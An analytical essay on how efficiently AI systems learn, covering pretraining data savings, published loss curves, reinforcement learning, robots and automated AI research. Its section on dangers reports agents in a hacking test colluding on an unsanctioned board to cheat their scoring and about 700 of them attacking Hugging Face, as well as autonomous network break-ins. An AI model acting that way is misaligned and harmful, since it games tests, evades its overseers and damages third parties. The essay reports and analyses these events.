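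A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words. As in the BabyLM contest, that is well within the range of what a child hears and reads. But at this scale, a tenfold gain in data efficiency yields only modest performance. The ensemble did as well as an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, about a ninth of the text used to train GPT-2.

A model can also write more text to train on. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents, such as two about the same subject, and trained a model to write the second document when given the first. The model then wrote new documents based on existing ones, and they trained a fresh model on both the real and the generated text. The generated documents often took an idea from the original and presented it quite differently.

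Yang and colleagues compared using the invented documents with repeating the real text for the same amount of computation. They also trained a third model on 20 times as much real text. The invented documents produced up to 60 per cent of the improvement that the extra real text did. Unlike TinyStories, the invented text contained nothing from a stronger model, so the improvement must have come from learning more from the same words.

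These savings overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied together. The contest's factor of ten already includes repeated text, enormous networks and ensembles, yet it is less than the earlier estimate of 28, which multiplied the savings from repetition and size alone. The savings also may not hold for leading models. Kim and colleagues predict from their data scaling laws that theirs will, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens of text, and DeepSeek used about 20,000 times as many. Even with a tenfold saving at that scale, DeepSeek's model would need about 12,000 times as much text as a person encounters, and a great deal of extra computation.

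### Better methods or better text

Patel and Han designed an experiment to measure how much of the progress so far came from learning more efficiently, which research on saving data doesn't show. They published the results in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

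At the largest scale tested, models trained on the newer text reached a given score with a twelfth of the computation needed on the older text, a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency. The newer recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

When a developer divides compute most efficiently between network size and text, the number of tokens grows roughly as the square root of compute. On this rough estimate, the 3.7-fold gain from six years of published improvements in method reduced the text that a small model needs by a factor of only about 1.9. Better text reduced it by a factor of about 3.5, but that was because people got better at choosing what to train on.

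The separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold should multiply to about 44-fold, but when Patel and Han measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years. They had concluded that the two contributions were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Either the gains overlap more than they concluded or the measurements are noisy, so the exact ratio between the contributions of data and method is doubtful.

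A more serious problem is that the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of what GPT-4 used, and some improvements matter only in much bigger models. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design that sends each token through only part of the network might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four at 10²⁵. The small size of the runs may be why Patel and Han found much slower progress than the threefold a year that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated.

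Filtering might also matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing what they learn from better text. If so, the experiment overstates the importance of data as well as understating that of methods. Patel and Han acknowledge both possibilities. They add that many technical advances since 2019 kept very large training runs from failing rather than saving computation, and a test on small models can't detect that benefit.

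The experiment therefore supports Patel's view of pretraining, at least for small models. It doesn't test the claim that hired experts drive progress, because all the training text came from the web.

### The losses that companies have published

Until recently, outsiders had almost no way to check whether the leading models were improving at pretraining itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should compare models this way. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

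*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that word after "I really like". The model's overall loss is the average of this value over every token in the test text. The table gives some of the figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

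| Company | Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
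| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The lower numbers don't mean that Anthropic's models predict text better. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out, each company uses its own test text and its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next token rose from about 40 per cent for GPT-4o to 47 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. (This is a geometric average.)

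Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for this speed-up as roughly four to ten times.

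This is surprising because a scaling law predicts that progress gets harder. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. If compute grew at a steady rate and nothing else changed, the curve would flatten.

Anthropic's curve also became steeper, but much less so. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the best unreleased model in November, it fell at about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. These rates depend heavily on the endpoints chosen, but they give little reason to think the whole industry found a way to speed up pretraining sevenfold.

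### Why a lower loss need not mean better use of data

The published charts show loss by date, while sample efficiency depends on the loss reached with a given amount of data. A model's loss will fall if its developer uses more text, better-chosen text or a larger network, even if the training method stays the same. Neither curve includes the number of tokens or parameters for each point. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. That chart still wouldn't show how much data each model used, because a developer can use the same compute to train a small network on a lot of text or a large network on less.

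According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. This is good evidence that enormous training runs weren't the main cause, but it reveals little about how much data the models used. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token could train on 167 trillion tokens within that limit, five times as many as DeepSeek's. Better algorithms can also reduce computation without reducing the amount of text needed.

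In OpenAI's case, delayed scaling is a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that the company reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and then used the computing power it had been accumulating for larger runs. Five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough time for a very large training run, since outside estimates put the length of one at three to four months.

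gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. It fits the data well. Spread over the 30 months from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the fall in loss is about 0.057 a year, a little over a third of the rate since February. It would also explain why Anthropic's curve has a much gentler bend, if Anthropic had no similar backlog. But part of gw's explanation is two years of research, and some of that research could have made the models learn more from each token. Delayed scaling removes the need for a sudden breakthrough in 2026 without ruling out gradual improvement.

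The way companies measure improvement can also make new methods look better than they are. Davidson describes a natural approach, which is to estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match the new model. If the new model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶, the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. But if the new methods work best in large runs, some of that gain comes from the increase in scale. To correct for this, Davidson suggests training with the new methods at last year's scale of 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold. A similar test that held the text fixed would measure progress in data efficiency.

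There are also problems with how loss is measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 270. The loss per token is 0.9 if the passage is divided into 300 tokens, but 1.0 if it is divided into 270 longer ones, even though the predictions are just as good. OpenAI's newer system generally uses fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its models had improved more by 2024 than the chart suggests, and the later acceleration is smaller than it appears.

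The same post reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Its author doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. That text is code from OpenAI's own software, so a developer could lower the loss by training on a larger share of code, with little effect on how well the model predicts other text.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how misleading a model's next-token prediction score could become if companies had a reason to manipulate it. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. More realistically, a developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in hidden words. Such a model could learn more from its text than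 a standard one and still score worse at predicting the next token.

Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, and o3's was only 0.002 lower, but the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, scores rose from 130 to 140.5 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan attributes gains like these to large-scale reinforcement learning, where the amount of text matters much less.

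## Whether machines are learning faster by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the data consists mostly of the learner's own attempts, so pretraining loss can't show whether this kind of learning is becoming more efficient. The best-known evidence that it is slow comes from games. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Bouchard cites, began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play, and then practised against versions of itself for 44 days. Knoche estimates from the published details that this practice added 13,300 years of play. That total is divided among twelve programs training side by side, so each had about 1,100 years of practice, far more than any professional.

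Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s provide a longer record. In 2015 a DeepMind program called DQN learned to play them from the screen alone, using 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play. Within about five years, the most ambitious projects were using 90 billion frames, or 47.6 years of play, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021). But simulated play was so fast that developers had little reason to use less of it. By 2019 a program called MuZero could play through more than ten years of games in 12 hours.

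Dorner measured how much gameplay the best program at each date needed to equal DQN's median score. The amount halved about every 11 months, or every 10 to 18 months when the target was a later program's score. On tasks of controlling a simulated body from camera images, it halved every four to nine months. Progress was uneven, with almost none on Atari in 2016. Two of the most sample-efficient results of 2019 came from essentially a 2017 program with different settings, which supports Knoche's argument that some of the inefficiency persisted because nobody was trying to remove it.

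### Practising inside a prediction

The main way to reduce how much real experience a learner needs is to have it practise inside a world model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the learner then needs real experience only to find out how the environment behaves, and does its trial and error inside the model.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, introduced, is the clearest example. One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called a state. A second takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates a state's value, meaning how much reward the program can expect from there on. Before each move, the program imagines several sequences of actions. It scores a sequence of three,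 for example, as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

where the r's are the predicted rewards, V(s₃) is the estimated value of the state it ends in, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The program then takes the action that leads to the best results, and trains its suggestions to match.

The program also reuses old experience. A recording from early in training shows the results of weak play, which are a poor guide to what the current program could achieve from the same position. So the program searches again from the recorded screen with its current networks and learns from the new estimate, and it can repeat this many times for the same screen.

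Imagining too far ahead is risky because errors build up. If each predicted step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 15-step sequence is entirely right 86 per cent of the time, and a 100-step sequence only 37 per cent.

The usual test of how quickly machines learn by trial and error allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, a little under two hours of play per game. Researchers rescale the results so that random play scores 0 and an average person, after similar practice, scores 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

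### What the failures have in common

A few very high scores inflate the mean. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, the program scored almost 14 times as high as a person. If each game's score were capped at 1, the human level, the mean would be 0.66. In the 11 games where the program scored below the human level, it averaged a fifth of the human score. In Private Eye, where the player searches a city for clues and stolen goods, it got about 100 points, compared with nearly 70,000 for a person.

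Knoche points out that the program does well when rewards come quickly and often. Most of the games in which people beat every learning program in the comparison require a long series of actions before any reward, systematic exploration of a maze, or patient timing. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) notes that random play will almost certainly never manage this within the two hours. A world model can't help here, because a program that has never received a reward has no data from which to predict one on the far side. A person guesses the aim at once, using the kind of prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues hid in their altered game.

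Still, EfficientZero V2's score of zero in Freeway was avoidable, since several simpler programs scored over 20, against a person's 30. Designers can also encourage a program to explore by giving it an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57, which used such rewards, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the full Atari collection, but it needed far more than two hours of play. So known methods can explore, but no program has yet done so across all the games with about as little play as a person needs. This shortfall is more serious than it looks, because the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026).

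Progress on the two-hour test seems to have slowed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reported that the first EfficientZero beat DQN's median score, though not its mean, with a five-hundredth of the data. That amounts to halving the data needed every nine months from 2015 to 2021. The mean score then rose from 1.90 to 2.43 by 2024, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the best.

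In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues took an older program without a world model and combined five copies of its network. This raised the average of the middle half of its results from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. When they instead made the single network about five times larger, the score fell to 0.72. The larger network probably overfitted its few hours of play, although language models become more data-efficient as they grow. Knoche's argument from the size of the brain therefore depends on a training method that can use the extra size.

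### Learning from recordings

Dreamer 4, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the video game Minecraft without playing it. Its task in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, was to obtain a diamond. The steps include gathering wood, making a series of better tools and digging deep underground, and they take an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

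Hafner and colleagues had 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. They first trained a world model to predict the video, given the players' actions. They then trained the program to imitate the players and to predict which situations earned a reward. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It did not play the real game until the test, in which it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent. A large model that had learned only by imitation made the pickaxe in 11 per cent.

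This is an impressive demonstration that practice in imagination can add skill, but it is much less impressive as a match for human learning. The recordings amount to more than 100 days of nonstop play by people who already knew the game. That is more than an earlier version needed when it learned by itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of that version found a diamond within 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed. Dreamer 4's main advantage is that it can learn without having to act while half-trained, which matters more for a robot than for a game.

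Dreamer 4 also made progress on learning from video, one of the obstacles that Bouchard names. Its world model learned about the game mostly from video without a record of the players' actions. When the researchers supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still predicted the effects of actions 85 to 100 per cent as well as it did with all of them, depending on the measure.

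### Robots in 2026

Robots can't practise a thousand times faster than real time, so learning from less experience matters more for them. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting and assembling parts. Each time the arm tried something, a world model generated videos of what would have happened if the arm had moved slightly differently. Average success rose from 56 to 82 per cent, while training time fell from 83 minutes to 64. On assembly, the hardest task, success was only 42 per cent.

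The imagined videos can be wrong, and a robot that learns from them may come to expect success from movements that would fail. Xue and colleagues therefore gave the videos little weight while the robot was unsure what to do, and more as it became confident. They also kept retraining the world model on the robot's real attempts. The model's predictions were far worse when it had seen only human demonstrations, perhaps because skilled people seldom show what happens when things go wrong. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success on four tasks from 43 to 75 per cent.

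Pretraining has further reduced the extra practice needed. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable more quickly after 15 minutes of practice, or two hours counting the time spent resetting the equipment. A large pretrained model proposed each movement, and a small network learned by trial and error to correct it. Half of the robot's final attempts were faster than any demonstration by a person operating it remotely. But the robot practised only the last, delicate stage of a task that the pretrained model could already attempt.

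Robots can also learn simple tasks from demonstrations alone. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports 59 per cent success on ten tasks, such as opening a jar, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of demonstrations per task, success rose to 83 per cent. The model had been pretraining for over eight months. Generalist AI had trained its previous model on more than half a million hours of recorded physical activity, about five times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake. The ratio for text is much larger, though the teenager can do far more with their hands than the robots can.

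At least for short tasks close to what the robot already knows, these results weaken Patel's claim that robots lag because they learn much less efficiently than people. They don't yet show that a robot could cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen after spending an afternoon there.

### Whether imagined experience counts

All these savings look smaller if imagined practice counts as data, and Byrnes thinks it should when comparing machines with people. A person couldn't rehearse AlphaZero's 40 million games, which would take 76 years without a break at a minute each. A commenter suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible. If he is right, people learn more than AlphaZero does from each game, real or imagined.

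The best answer to Byrnes is that a real game can reveal a fact the learner didn't know, such as how an opponent responds to a new opening, while a learner can use an imagined game only to work out the consequences of what its world model already contains. The rules of chess are short, so a learner can pick them up from a few games and do the rest by calculation, but it can't calculate where the clues are in Private Eye.

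Counting imagined experience as data also gives odd results. Wang and colleagues compared EfficientZero V2 with TD-MPC2 on a set of simulated control tasks. After the same amount of real practice, their average scores were almost equal, at 723 and 741. But EfficientZero V2 imagines 32 states each time it plans, and TD-MPC2 imagines 9,216. If those states counted as data, TD-MPC2 would seem 288 times less efficient despite scoring about the same. Imagined states are better counted as computation. Byrnes's objection then becomes a claim that people need both less real data and less computation than machines. He believes this, but the number of real games alone can't show whether he is right.

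### Learning to drive

The same dispute affects the comparison with driverless cars. A teenager learns to drive in 20 hours by Patel's estimate, or 30 by Byrnes's, which is 600 to 900 miles at 30 miles an hour. Knoche puts Waymo's total at about 200 million miles without a human driver, and that of Tesla's customers at 10 billion miles with a person supervising. Waymo's cars have driven at least 220,000 times as far as the teenager, and Tesla's at least 11 million times. If the comparison instead counts all the teenager's waking hours, and converts the cars' miles to hours at the same speed, the ratios fall to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude, which by this count fits Tesla but not Waymo.

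Waymo's cars carry passengers without a supervisor after a fiftieth of Tesla's mileage, so mileage is a poor measure of what a machine needs in order to learn. The companies also differ in other ways, such as their sensors and where their cars operate. Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles, which would increase its total at least tenfold if included, though the simulator had to learn from real driving.

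Knoche blames part of the difference on the small computer in the car, since a small network needs more data to reach the same standard. The scaling formula for text gives a rough idea of how much more. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a network with 32 billion parameters, about the most Tesla's computer can hold, needs 7 times as much data as one a thousand times larger to get within 0.2 of the lowest possible loss, and about 300 times as much to get within 0.12. The smaller network can never get within 0.1, however much data it has. Driving may follow a different formula, but this pattern would explain why a car could improve quickly at first and then need enormous mileage for the last gains in reliability.

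Size can't be the only obstacle. If it were, a company could put a much larger computer in a test car, or have a network in a data centre drive a simulated one, and show the system learning to drive from a few dozen hours of practice. Knoche concedes that some ideas are still missing, and these mainly concern how to build a world model that carries over to new situations.

### Attempts by language models

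Language models also practise by trial and error. *The data black hole at the center of AI* contrasts their hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task with the one or two a student might make at a textbook problem. GRPO, the training method Patel describes, makes attempts that scored above the average for that task more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a task 1 per cent of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

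Each attempt also provides very little information. If the chance of success is p, the average information in a pass or fail, measured in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail verdict provides an average of one bit of information when a model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A worked solution of 1,000 tokens, at about four bits a token, contains as much information as 50,000 verdicts at that lower success rate. Most of those bits concern the wording, so the comparison exaggerates the solution's value, but it helps explain why companies pay experts to write solutions. A person who fails can also often work out which step went wrong, whereas basic GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, assigns equal blame to every token of a failed attempt.

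Reusing old attempts is harder for language models than for systems that play Atari games. The attempts come from an earlier version of the model, so training has to correct for how much more or less likely the current version is to make them. The exact correction divides each token's new probability by its old one and multiplies the results together. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1 per cent more likely, the attempt gets a weight of about 21,000 and far outweighs the others. Developers therefore limit the correction and generally use each batch of attempts only briefly. Successful attempts stay useful for longer, because developers can add them to the fine-tuning data for later models, which then don't have to find the same solutions again.

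Knoche expects language models to need far fewer real attempts once they can plan and practise inside a world model. One commenter replies that the training environment already serves this purpose for programming, because running the code takes less compute than predicting the result and is more accurate. A world model would save more where each real attempt is slow or expensive, as when an AI researcher has to train a large model to test an idea. Developers already have language models play customers and patients so that another model can practise on them. How well that works depends on how closely the simulated person behaves like a real one.

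## Which dangers depend on learning quickly

A system that learns slowly can still be dangerous from the day of its release if it has had enough data or enough chances to practise. It needs to learn as quickly as a person only when its developers can't teach it a skill beforehand, either because examples are scarce or because circumstances change faster than anyone can retrain it.

### Break-ins and a proof

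The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can hack into simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, had undergone a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

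AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level.

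In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents in the test had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

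The agents learned a lot about their surroundings in a few days. Copies of a model normally can't pool what they learn until a developer retrains it, but these agents did so by writing to one another, and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Within hours they had worked out the correct answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round it. A person who misread a situation this badly would look like a poor learner, but this mistake led the agents to attack Hugging Face.

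The third case did no harm, but it is the most impressive intellectually. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If every agent ran the whole time, their combined work came to about a century. No person could work that many hours, so the proof doesn't show that the agents learned more from each hour than a mathematician does.

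### Why these skills were within reach

GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to the model family that learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people, so fast learning may have helped with the break-ins. But hacking and mathematics also suit models that learn slowly. The internet is full of code and published proofs. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a break-in has succeeded, so a model can practise without an expert to mark its work. A failed attempt in a simulation uses only computing power.

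These features make some of the worst forms of misuse possible without human-like sample efficiency. Persuasion lacks these features, since nobody can make a thousand practice attempts on the same minister.

The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to loss of control. The agents pursued a goal their developer hadn't given them, and the developer didn't notice in time. They didn't need to learn as efficiently as a person to do this. But they were running on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July. It would be much harder for agents to keep themselves running for months without that support.

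### The shortages that AI research might meet

The dispute is sharpest over automated AI research, because AI systems that learn slowly might develop one that learns quickly. Forethought's September 2026 analysis of data bottlenecks examines whether a shortage of data could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. It considers an explosion driven by better software, with the supply of chips growing only slowly.

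Developers can run short of data in three ways. They may need more of what they already have, such as encyclopedia articles (*quantity*). They may need better demonstrations of the same skills (*quality*). Or they may need data on a skill that their current data leaves out (*coverage*). A collection of finished financial models, for example, doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a serious obstacle during the explosion, because better software gets the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. This seems right, but the experiments still need computing power, and some new methods show their benefit only in very large training runs. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, though it classes the problem as a shortage of computing power rather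 than data.

Data quality is a bigger worry. So far, developers have improved their data mostly by filtering out bad text and paying experts, and both methods draw on what people already know. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It expects a single slowdown in progress, when AI passes the level of the best human data, and notes that data in many areas is already close to that level without an obvious slowdown.

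Over the six years covered by Patel and Han's experiment, better text made their small models 12 times as compute-efficient, and better methods made them 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, text accounted for about two thirds of the progress. Had the text stopped improving, the same progress would have taken 2.9 times as long, a greater slowdown than Forethought expects. But the slowdown stays below a factor of two if the text keeps improving at at least a quarter of its old pace, which is a fairly undemanding condition. This is a rough check, and results from such small models may not apply to leading ones.

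### The paradigm tax

Forethought's most interesting argument is about what the training data covers. It considers AI systems that, working alone, can make as much research progress as a company's human researchers working alone. Forethought expects those systems to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but worse at learning from a few examples. Much of their skill would come from the large amount of human writing about today's methods, including tutorials, forum answers and billions of lines of code.

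If AI systems invent a replacement for the transformer, there will be no tutorials on it. They could write a paper about the new method and train the next model on that paper, but today's models mastered the transformer by seeing people explain it, use it and argue about it in an enormous variety of settings, not by reading one paper. AI could generate similarly varied material about its own inventions, but this would take extra work, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human text. Forethought calls this extra work the "paradigm tax". Until a developer has done it, AI might be a worse researcher with the new method than with the old one. A developer could avoid the work by ignoring promising methods that are too unfamiliar, but that would slow progress too.

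This is a case where poor sample efficiency would make AI safer, by slowing it down. Forethought expects the effect to be modest because developers can improve how models learn from machine-written text, from their prompts, or from data in general. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this view some support, since a model that can learn a new game within its prompt may not need a million tutorials about it. But a person needs months to understand a new approach to machine learning, compared with minutes for a game. The Kalamang experiment is less favorable to this view, because models gained much more from a grammar's example sentences than from its explanations, and a new method comes with very few examples.

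Forethought argues that such obstacles slow progress but don't stop it from accelerating. For example, the first three big advances might take 12 months, 8 months and a little over 5 months, each two thirds as long as the one before. If data problems made every advance take 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each would still be two thirds as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

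The conclusion holds only if the handicap stays about the same at every step. If it grew by half each time, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if each invention took AI further from anything people have written about. Forethought expects the handicap to disappear once AI can learn new ideas without a large body of text. Either could come first, depending on how soon AI gets better at learning from little data.

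### Whether a learning method transfers

After the explosion, AI would have to learn thousands of jobs that its developers never trained it for. Forethought expects it to do so quickly, because a learning method developed on digital tasks should work elsewhere even if the network it trained does not. Its most striking example is people, who can learn mathematics even though evolution shaped their way of learning for life on the savannah. AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, because they could test whether a learning method transfers to new tasks. Forethought suggests digital tests such as an online fantasy game and a government's antiquated computer systems.

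The best-known examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, but it needed millions of games of self-play and the rules to simulate them. Transformers work on images as well as text, but Li and Xu's vision transformer failed on most ARC puzzles until they adapted it. EfficientZero V2 beat people at many Atari games with under two hours of play, but it scored zero in Freeway.

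There is also a general reason to expect efficiency to transfer less well than the method itself. A learner that needs few examples must already favour some answers over others, and the assumptions that help in one field may be wrong in another. EMPA learned simple video games about as fast as people because its assumptions fitted those games. Refining a method on software tasks might build in the assumptions that feedback arrives quickly and that the learner can always start again. Those assumptions also hold for an online game and a government database, so testing on other digital tasks wouldn't reveal the problem.

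People learn efficiently in fields that their ancestors never encountered, which answers much of this objection. The evidence is imperfect, because people designed school subjects, tools and jobs for other people to learn, but it shows that one learner can be efficient across a very wide range of tasks. It is strong evidence that an efficient, general method can exist, and weaker evidence that a laboratory would recognise one from digital tests. Forethought also allows for a few real-world tests, which would probably do more to settle the matter than any number of digital ones.

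Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that the explosion will begin, because the AIs doing the research that starts it would be inefficient learners. Patel has raised this doubt, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* he also complains that people either dismiss the idea of AI speeding up AI research or "just assume that God pops out the other end".

Forethought has doubts about this stage, which it says has not been its focus. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to fairly similar tasks. If that continues, developers may have to build training data for nearly every part of AI research, perhaps by recording what researchers do on their screens.

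### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The assessment's main finding, as summarised in Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is that AI abilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

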